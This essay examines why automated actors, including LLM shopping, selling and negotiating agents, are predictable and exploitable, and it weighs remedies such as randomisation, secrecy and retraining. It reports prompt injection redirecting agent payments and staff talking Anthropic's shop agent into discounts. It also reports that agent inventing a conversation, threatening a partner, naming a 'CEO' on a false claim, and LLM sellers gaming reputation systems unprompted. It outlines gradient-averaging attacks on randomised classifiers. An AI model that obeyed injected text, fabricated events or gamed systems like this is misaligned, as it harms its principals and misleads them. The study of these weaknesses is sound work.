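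Software could have recognised the Antonia's false position as well as a navigator could. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers a third of a nautical mile in a minute, so a sudden jump of hundreds of miles is impossible. A rule that rejects such jumps takes little computation and works the same way every time. It would miss a false position that drifted slowly away from the true one. To detect that, a person or a program would have to compare the reported position with another source, such as radar or a view of the coast.

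Pilots have other instruments to fall back on when GPS fails, but frequent false alarms make their judgment less reliable. Spoofed signals can trigger a warning to pull up when an aircraft is at a safe altitude. One commercial pilot told CNN that crews sometimes have to switch off terrain warnings. Ron Hay, who heads an international federation of pilots' associations, fears that pilots are becoming desensitised and may lose trust in the system. Ignoring a false warning avoids a needless climb, but crews that learn to ignore every warning may also ignore a real one. An adversary could produce this predictable response just by causing enough false alarms.

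## Language-model agents as buyers, sellers and negotiators

Software agents built on language models now shop, run small stores and haggle on people's behalf. The same request can produce a different answer each time, because a language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates. This may make the agents seem harder to predict than Timber Hill's pricing program.

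But this randomness may affect only the wording. An agent could explain its purchase differently each time and still always buy the same toothpaste, and a rival toothpaste seller needs to predict only the purchase.

### Different words, same choice

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six language models play versions of matching pennies, with each decision in a fresh conversation. In the simplest version, neither move was better, and the prompt labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. In all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player, Gemma 4 reasoned about the game and then picked the letter the prompt listed first. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

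Because Foster listed each letter first half the time, the totals came out close to 50–50, the right frequency. But an opponent who knew the order of the letters could have won almost every round. Although prompts are usually private, the order of products on a shopping page is visible.

Models' bargaining habits don't depend only on wording. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 study of supply-chain bargaining, found that each model tended towards its own split of the gains between buyer and seller. When the researchers replaced free conversation with structured messages, the split moved for some models, but five showed no detectable change in the buyer's share.

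### Learning a trick once

Rivals can reuse what they learn from one copy of a program on another if the copies make the same choices. Foster checked how often two separate replies to the same prompt gave the same move. Among matching players that had reasoned first, Haiku's replies agreed at least 90% of the time and Luna's at least 95%. Players using the right probabilities would have agreed half the time.

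A trick that works on a shopping agent is more valuable when many shoppers use the same model. Suppose a trick costs $100 to discover and earns $2 each time it works. It would lose money if it worked on only one shopper, but it recovers its cost after 50, and a popular model may serve millions.

Foster's agents all shared the same prompt, though, and real owners write their own. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models almost the same game in different words and found that they considered the game-theory solution far less often and chose erratically. A trick that works on one agent is therefore most likely to work on others with the same model and similar instructions, such as agents serving customers of the same shopping service.

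### What shopping agents buy

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. An agent looked at the page and bought one. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, so they could separate the effect of each feature.

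They gave each product a score, $U$, that adds up the effects of its features. The chance that the agent buys product $j$ is then

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to the score and being in the first column added 1.122. These estimates imply that if all eight products were otherwise identical, the one at the top left would get 37% of purchases, about three times an even share of 12.5%. The other two models also preferred the top row, but favoured different columns.

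| Model | Chance of buying the top-left product | Most favoured position | Chance of buying the product there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | Top row, first | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | Top row, second | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | Top row, third | 20% |

All three models were less likely to buy a product labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one labelled "Overall Pick". Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly change the position effect. The bias also remained when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so it doesn't come from how they read images.

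Sellers usually can't choose their position on the page, but they can change their text. Allouah and colleagues gave another language model data on competitors' sales and asked it to rewrite one product's description. One round of edits significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, but most rewrites had no clear effect. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping, which is a useful advantage on a page where the average share is 12.5%.

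*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) coins the term "mecha-nudge" for a change that steers agents without making the choice materially worse for people. One example is adding "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A person already reading the reviews might ignore the phrase, so the agent's owner might see nothing suspicious when checking the listing after a bad purchase.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) calculates how much more a seller could charge after adding such a cue without becoming less attractive to the agent. The models responded to the cues in partly similar ways, which helps a seller who doesn't know which model a customer uses. The study also found a strong bias towards options that came first.

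Model updates can spoil these tricks. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and market shares shifted substantially. But sellers can repeat the test on the new version, so an update protects shoppers only until sellers have done that. All three models in the store experiment are now old, and newer models may not share the exact preferences in the table.

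### Fake awards and fast offers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market where shopping agents could talk to the sellers, unlike the agents in Allouah and colleagues' study. Each customer had an agent that searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

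To test for manipulation, the researchers gave some businesses descriptions containing false claims, such as invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, which hides commands to the agent in ordinary text. Prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though a strongly worded injection had some effect on Gemini.

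A seller could still exploit the models that resisted manipulation, without deceiving them, by replying first, because every model strongly favoured the first offer. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, while in most conditions the third almost never won. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only about 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors.

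These rates show that agents tend to accept the first offer, but they don't measure how much customers lose as a result. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the businesses were also identical here, accepting the first offer did no harm. This tendency hurts customers when a seller learns to send a mediocre offer before better ones arrive.

An owner might fix this with a simple rule to collect several offers before paying, but more options don't guarantee a better choice. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

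### A shop that gave things away

People can also exploit an agent just by asking. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over workplace chat. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom were trying to make it misbehave.

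Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and the shop lost money. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius conceded the point and announced that it would stop using discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, other businesses using the model could have the same weakness.

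The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and a second agent became its manager. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and weeks with a loss became rare.

The manager probably deserves little of the credit. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more than a discount would have. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first.

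Fixed procedures helped more. Claudius had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made its quotes higher and more realistic. The requirement probably made the shop both more predictable and harder to exploit.

Anthropic made several changes at once, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed a certain option, and Claudius accepted the claim. It eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

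### Facing a stronger negotiator

An agent may also lose to one running on a better model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade and how they liked to negotiate. Agents then did all the bargaining, and the employees met only to swap items. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes four parallel markets. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and didn't know this at first.

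Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. The 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so both differences were more than a tenth of the average price. Employees with Haiku agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. These figures don't show that Opus predicted what Haiku would do, since it could have done better by arguing more effectively or finding better trades.

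*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) separates the skill of the agent asking for money from the weakness of the agent giving it away. In each of 1,049 negotiations among 15 agents, one agent had $100 and instructions to keep it, and the other tried to get some of it. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, while the identity of the agent asking explained only 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

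Exploiting a weak holder therefore took little skill. The holders that lost least tended to be the ones that refused the first request. Models can also learn to refuse through training. A small model trained to imitate two holders that never lost money cut its losses from 95% to 1%, which counts against premise 3. But the holder's whole task was to keep the money, so it could refuse everything, which a shop can't do without losing its customers.

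*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that in ordinary sales, larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. It also found that the choice of the seller's model affected the outcome more than the choice of the buyer's.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that language-model sellers exploited weaknesses in a simulated market's reputation system without being told to. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every request to design a spoofing strategy in the trading simulator described earlier.

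### Can a language model flip a coin?

Randomising would protect an agent in games like matching pennies if the agent could do it properly. Foster's main game is a version in which one outcome has a far larger prize than the others. Each cell shows the model's winnings followed by the opponent's, for one of the sets of prizes Foster used.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
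| Model plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Model plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, the model should play Top only half the time, even though Top offers the $80 prize. If it plays Top with probability $p$, the opponent earns $10p + 20(1-p)$ dollars from Left and $20p + 10(1-p)$ from Right. These are equal only when $p = 1/2$, whatever the size of the model's prize. The opponent should play Left one time in eight.

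In games with this ratio of prizes, all six models played Top in at least 95% of their replies after reasoning. In an earlier experiment with the same ratio, 96% of people also played Top. An opponent who expected this would always play Right and earn $20 instead of the equilibrium average of $15. The model would then get $10 from playing Top, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the correct probabilities and then argued for a single move. In one reply, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, but it chose Top because it had to pick something.

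On their own, none of the models reliably followed the probabilities they were given either. When Foster told them to choose one letter with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, five of the six chose the likelier letter every time. Showing the models their earlier choices didn't solve the problem. When the target was 50–50, five of them got close by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, a pattern an opponent could easily predict.

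Training models to behave as helpful assistants may be partly responsible for their predictability. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. If a model was 90% likely to play rock, the program played paper. In some rounds, the "aligned" models, which had received this further training, were more deterministic than the base models ever were.

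### Does a random-number tool help?

Foster then let the models request random numbers between 0 and 1. A model told to pick J with probability 1/3, for example, could request a number and pick J if it was below 1/3. When the prompt specified the probabilities, the models' average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce.

In the game itself, the models had to decide whether to use the tool and which probabilities to aim for. Foster calculated how much an opponent could gain by learning from half of a model's replies to a prompt and playing against the other half. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium earnings, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. The last column covers only the versions with a larger top prize.

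| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | How often the model used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma 4 rarely used it once one prize was larger, apparently because it had already decided on a move. Nemotron used it almost every time but aimed for the wrong probabilities. In the opponent's role in the $80 game, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. A rival who always played Top would then average about

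$$0.306 \times \$80 + 0.694 \times \$10 = \$31,$$

compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

The opponent in these calculations needed only five replies per prompt for the three commercial models and 20 for the others. That is far fewer than the 96 rounds needed to measure the 60/40 coin player's habit, because it takes few replies to identify a choice that a model almost always makes. But no opponent learned or adapted during play, and the prompt described each game as a one-time decision, without mentioning that an opponent might have studied the model's earlier choices.

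Suitable instructions may make more capable models less predictable. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models randomised more when the prompt explained that uniform random play was the equilibrium, while weaker ones stayed deterministic whatever the prompt. But against weak opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and tried to exploit the opponents' patterns, which could make the models vulnerable to an opponent pretending to be weak.

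### Agents that can discuss the trick

Language-model agents can understand a warning, a defence that Timber Hill's program lacked. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee offered Claudius a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The manager cancelled the plan immediately, without the software rewrite that Timber Hill had needed.

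However, the warning came from a person, and an agent that understands a warning doesn't always change what it does. Claudius accepted the argument against staff discounts but soon resumed them. In two of the replies that Foster read, Gemini named the 2001 study the game came from but still argued for a single move.

An agent's suspicions can also be wrong. During the first phase, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop. False alarms can teach a flight crew to ignore warnings, and a rival might be able to provoke false suspicion on purpose to similar effect.

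Newer models seem harder to fool with familiar tricks, as Sonnet 4.5 was in the simulated market. But Bansal and colleagues tested a fixed set of tactics, whereas Anthropic's employees could keep inventing new ones. In the second phase, when the shop ran on Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, employees were still finding tricks that worked.

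## How an automated actor can make itself harder to predict

Anthropic's repeated repairs to its shopkeeping agent are consistent with premise 3, that an automated actor cannot easily disguise or repair its policy. But an owner can randomise, hide or keep updating a policy without putting a person back into each decision. These remedies can add ordinary errors, make decisions harder to explain, or lead the policy to treat similar people differently, so whether premise 3 holds depends on how serious these drawbacks are.

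### Getting the odds right

Suppose a firm has one guard for two sites, worth 3 and 1. An attacker picks a site and gains its value if the guard is at the other one. If the guard is at the first site with probability $p$, an attack there costs the firm $3(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on the second site costs it $p$. An attacker who knows $p$ picks whichever is larger, so the firm should make them equal:

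$$3(1-p) = p, \quad \text{which gives } p = 0.75.$$

| Policy | Loss if the attacker picks the first site | Loss if the attacker picks the second site | Loss to an attacker who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first site | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Guard the first site 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The most random policy is the worst of the three here, and it wasn't the safest in the game with the hidden gold coins either. The firm may also be wrong about what the sites are worth. If the first site is really worth 5, guarding it 75% of the time loses 1.25 on average to a well-informed attacker, whereas always guarding it still loses 1.

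Randomising also increases the average loss when the attacker doesn't know the policy. If the attacker picks a site by tossing a coin, always guarding the first site loses 0.5 on average, while the 75% policy loses 0.75. If every attacker either knows the policy or tosses a coin, randomising reduces the average loss only when more than half of them know the policy.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

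Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, so a checkpoint open one day was closed the next. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that draws checkpoint schedules at random with carefully chosen odds. That November they began using it to schedule dog patrols too. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how it works.

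ARMOR treats security as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before responding. The paper illustrates the leader's advantage with a small example. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays A, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower then plays C, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader visibly commits to choosing between A and B with a fair coin, the follower does better with D, and the leader averages 3.5. The leader wants the follower to know the odds, because if the follower doesn't know them and plays C anyway, the leader averages only 1.5. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether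 this model suits every security problem. Those doubts don't affect the policy in the two-site game. That game is zero-sum, so by the minimax theorem the 75% policy is the safest choice whether or not the attacker is watching.

At the airport, security experts helped to estimate how much an attack on each target would harm the police and benefit different types of attacker. The largest game covered dog patrols at seven terminals. The police had 784 possible assignments, and each type of attacker had eight options, which were to attack one of the terminals or to stay away. The software calculated the best probabilities for the police to use in choosing among assignments, then drew a schedule at random using those probabilities.

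By the model's own scoring, three dog teams using ARMOR's odds did better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability (1.37 against −1.47 on Fridays, for example). Choosing with equal probability repeats the fair-coin mistake on a larger scale. But ARMOR chose its odds to maximise the model's score, so the comparison can't show whether the estimated payoffs matched reality.

There is little direct evidence that the system stopped attacks. Police at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR made several arrests, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a review by the research group behind ARMOR, reports that internal evaluations led the police to keep using the system for ten years. It adds that evaluation is not easy because security incidents are so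 rare.

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists several successors. US air marshals have used IRIS since 2009, and the Coast Guard uses PROTECT to plan patrols in ports including Boston and New York. Researchers tested TRUSTS in controlled experiments on the Los Angeles Metro. One of its aims was to deter fare dodging, which is common enough to measure.

Ten years of use suggests that randomising patrols is practical. Pita and colleagues report that ARMOR saved the police from having to draw up schedules, which people do badly because they tend to fall into patterns. The police could override the program when they had specific intelligence, but this made the patrols more predictable. Suppose there are two checkpoints for three roads, and the program picks roads A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. If an officer rules out road C, the program has to pick A and B every time.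 ARMOR warns officers when their changes badly distort the odds, but doesn't stop them.

Some stock exchanges, including London's, randomise timing instead. They end certain auctions at an unpredictable moment within a short window, which delays honest traders by only a few seconds. A trader who displays a large false order then can't be sure of cancelling it just before the trades happen. If the window lasts 30 seconds and every moment is equally likely, an order left in place for the first ten seconds has a one-in-three chance of trading.

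### When one attack beats every draw

In the two-site game, the attacker can't find a site that the guard never visits. Randomness gives no such protection if one attack works against every option the defender might randomly choose, and some image classifiers turned out to have this problem.

Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resized each image by a random amount and added a blank border of random width before a neural network labelled it. In their tests, an attack designed to work on a small, fixed set of these changes reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack designed for a much larger set as computationally impossible.

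Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, carried out such an attack by sampling. Let $f$ be the network's output, $x$ the image and $t$ a random change. The attacker needs the gradient, $\nabla_x$, which gives the direction in which to alter the pixels. It satisfies

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

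The best direction in which to adjust the image against the average random draw is the average of the directions for each draw. An attacker can therefore take a few random draws at each step, average their directions and adjust the image accordingly. The same averaging helps attackers design stickers that work against a camera from many angles.

The network's accuracy fell to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong all ten times it was tested. They needed only ten random draws per step of the attack to break another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network. Neither attack changed any pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

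According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a random defence now have to run checks of this kind. Averaging doesn't always work. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021), a standard version made no difference against a classifier that added random noise to its inputs. However, that was only one ready-made attack, and Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does.

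Noise is more useful against an attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs than against one who can inspect the classifier, as Athalye and colleagues could. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes adding noise to the outputs. In the simplified stop-sign program from the section on sensors, a small change to one pixel moved the score by 0.0001. If the owner adds random noise of about 0.01 to every reported score, an attacker needs roughly 80,000 queries before the change and 80,000 after it to measure that effect to within half its size. Attacks that change many pixels at once need far fewer. The paper also does not cover attackers who practise on a substitute model. If an attack developed that way also works on the original, noise in the original's outputs will not stop it.

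A random policy also does not protect against actions its designers left out. ARMOR's dog-patrol game covered only attacks on seven terminals. If an attacker chose a car park instead, the program would still divide the dogs randomly among the terminals.

### Leaving decisions about people to chance

Random checkpoints are easy to defend because drivers have no particular right to an unobstructed road. Random searches may even be fairer than searches based on a profile, because everyone faces the same odds. But a lender that randomly rejected some good applicants would treat identical people differently on something important to them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), accept that randomising a decision rule may make it harder to manipulate, but object that it leaves people less able to know how they are being judged.

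Randomness also makes misconduct easier to hide. An official who singles someone out can blame the random draw, and a single case isn't enough to tell whether that is true. The system's owner can record the odds and the random number behind each decision, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later. The owner has to keep this record secret until it is no longer useful to an attacker.

### Hiding the rule

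Keeping a decision rule secret seems easy, because the owner just has to say nothing. Researchers study the effects of this secrecy in strategic classification, the study of how people alter their data to suit a decision rule.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose natural credit score is at least 60. Applicants can add up to ten points, for instance by moving money between accounts, and will do so if it gets them a loan. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 70, everyone with a natural score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes. If it keeps the pass mark of 70 secret, it will reject a good applicant with a natural score of 65 who doesn't realise she needs five more points. A secret pass mark of 60 would avoid this, but anyone with a natural score of at least 50 who discovered the pass mark could get a loan.

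*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from keeping such a rule secret the "price of opacity". The price is not always positive, but the paper gives a condition under which it is, and recommends publishing the rule when that condition holds. In the example, publishing works perfectly only because the lender knows exactly how much applicants can raise their scores. Publishing also makes good applicants with scores between 60 and 70 waste effort reaching the pass mark.

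Keeping a decision rule secret can also be unfair. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research on people who learn about a hidden rule from the results of others like them. When some groups see fewer results than others, the decisions can become unfair between groups. For example, a loan applicant with a well-informed friend might be approved while an equally reliable applicant without one is rejected.

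People can also learn hidden rules by seeing how they are applied. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites a study of Chilean fish vendors which found that stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how the authorities decided whom to check, and so evade the ban more effectively. The law may also forbid secrecy. The European Union's data protection rules require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

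### A public rule that allows for gaming

Another option is to publish a rule that already accounts for people's attempts to game it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a test of this in Kenya, where lenders use phone data to decide how much credit to offer.

Their method starts with how far people will change their behaviour. Suppose a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of some behaviour, such as making a phone call, and changing that behaviour by $d$ units costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. The person's net gain is greatest when

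$$d = \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

People therefore change a behaviour more when the rule rewards it heavily or when it is easy to change. If everyone had the same cost $c$, they would all shift by the same amount and the owner could subtract it. Most of the damage comes from differences between people, because a high score might mean that someone is a good borrower or only that they are good at gaming the rule. A standard method chooses the weights $\beta$ that best fit people's natural behaviour, while the robust method chooses weights that best fit their behaviour after they have responded to those weights.

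The researchers recruited about 1,500 people and installed an app on their phones that recorded calls, texts and other use. They first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, to estimate how hard each one was to change. Then they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Some participants were told only which classification would earn the payment. Others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out how much they would be paid.

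The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call a person made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text they sent. The estimated costs imply that a typical participant would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week but making only one more call. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, plus 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

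The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the targets.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule public | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The published robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule, so switching to the robust method removed more than half of the increase caused by publishing. When nobody had a reason to game the rules, the robust method added only about 2% to the error. This is evidence against premise 3, because the owner gave up little accuracy for a policy that rivals could exploit less even though they could read it.

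The figures are imprecise, and the phone data explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so both rules were poor predictors to begin with. The conditions were also unusually favorable to secrecy. Participants who couldn't see a rule more often changed their behavior in the wrong direction than the right one, but each challenge lasted only a week, whereas a real lender's customers can share what they learn for years. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction: Online Appendix* (2026) reports that the researchers also made sure nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing the formula for the same target.

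Measuring how hard each behaviour is to change is expensive, so the researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each one. The guesses matched the experiment only loosely, but in simulations they improved the rule for income considerably and made almost no difference to the rule for intelligence. Even when a rule is published, some people can game it more easily than others. The researchers estimate that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability find it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

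### Retraining after each round of gaming

Many firms keep their rule secret and retrain it on recent data once people have adapted to it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an early version of the Kenyan study, simulates a case in which the most informative behaviour is also the easiest to fake. The standard rule's average squared error is 0.27 before anyone games it.

| Rule | Average squared error after people respond |
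|---|---|
| Standard | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Retrained three times | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Robust from the start | 1.94 |

This example was chosen to show how badly standard methods can fail. Retraining takes over a thousand rounds to approach the robust rule's performance, but three rounds achieve nearly all of the improvement. The more serious problem is the damage people can do in the first two rounds. The robust rule avoids those rounds, but it depends on good cost estimates. When those estimates were twice the true costs and ignored links between behaviours, its error rose to 10.8.

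Retraining can also produce a cycle, and anyone who understands the cycle can predict the next rule. In this simulation, each retraining used all the data collected so far. When each retraining used only the latest round, the rule never settled. A rule that rewards a behaviour leads people to fake it, so the behaviour looks uninformative in the next round of data. The retrained rule then gives it little weight, people stop faking it, and it looks informative again in the following round.

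In simulations based on the costs measured in Kenya, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than if the owner had never retrained it.

Frequent updates also have a drawback for the people a rule judges. A lender might reject someone in March whom it would have accepted in April, and it can't explain the decision unless it has kept the March version of the rule. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), another version of the Kenyan study, points out that retraining can respond to gaming only after the gaming has caused mistakes. It reports that several digital lenders restricted their lending after borrowers manipulated their rules.

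### Is repair faster than attack?

Whether updating protects an actor depends on how much a rival can take before the repair arrives. If finding a weakness costs $K$, each use of it earns $g$, and the rival can use it $n$ times before the owner fixes it, the rival's profit is

$$gn - K.$$

Faster repair reduces $n$. Veiby's gross gains from Timber Hill's program averaged about 13,000 kroner a week for roughly 19 weeks, so changing the pricing rule after the first week would have prevented most of the loss. Software could have checked the trading results for the repeated mistake.

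Fixing a policy takes longer when its mistakes take time to appear. A lender may not know for months that a borrower won't repay, and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* suggests that a social media platform may need years to discover that foreign actors have gamed its rankings. A fix may also leave related weaknesses open, as happened when KataGo's developers retrained it.

The owner can gain time by watching for probes. Take the bank customer who finds a secret transfer limit in ten attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of triggering an investigation, the bank has an 18% chance of catching the customer:

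$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 18\%.$$

If random errors force the customer to make 150 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. Noise and monitoring therefore work better together than separately. But that much noise meant giving the wrong answer a fifth of the time, which honest customers wouldn't tolerate. Extra checks on a small random sample of transfers would annoy far fewer people, but would also slow this customer down much less. The customer could also spread the attempts over several accounts. The bank would then have to look for patterns across accounts, which means watching honest customers more closely too.

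When a rival needs to succeed only once, the owner has to limit $g$, the gain from a single success. The owners of the Ethereum sandwich bots lost $25 million in about 12 seconds, and neither monitoring nor retraining would have saved them. If they had capped the purchases prompted by each of the eight lures at $100,000, they could have lost no more than $800,000. The Kenyan researchers did have a cap, so their app paid at most 1,000 shillings a week even if someone gamed their rule.

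A cap works even if the rival knows the whole policy, and the owner can explain it in a sentence. It also treats everyone alike, at least formally. However, it loses the owner some business. Capped sandwich bots would have missed some large, profitable trades, and a bank that limits every transfer inconveniences a customer buying a house. Caps set for each account also fail if a rival can open many accounts, so the owner also needs to limit total losses.

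A limit on total losses is one more rule that a rival can learn. If a market maker's program stops quoting for the rest of the day once it has lost 10,000 kroner, a competitor could inflict that loss in the morning and face less competition all afternoon. The owner could randomize the loss limit, but the program would then sometimes stop on days when it had only been unlucky.

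## What human discretion adds, and what it does not

If a trading program stops quoting whenever it has lost a set amount, a person who can override it can ask whether the day's losses came from bad luck or from a competitor's trap. Premise 4 is that such discretion supplies the unpredictability that full automation lacks. People might be unpredictable because they act randomly, refuse bargains they resent, or notice that someone is gaming the policy. They are much better at some of these than others, and software can copy part of what they do well.

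### Machines that out-guess people

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine at Bell Laboratories to play matching pennies against their colleagues. Shannon called his a mind-reading machine. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues describe how it worked in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020). It distinguished eight situations, based on whether the opponent had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his move between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the opponent had gone on to repeat or switch his move on the last two occasions. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Its record of the opponent's habits took up only 16 bits.

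Hagelbarger's machine, which used more memory, won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). Luck would almost never produce that margin over so many rounds. Its opponents lost about 0.065 a round, a third of what the 60/40 coin player loses to a best response, though they might have lost more to a better predictor.

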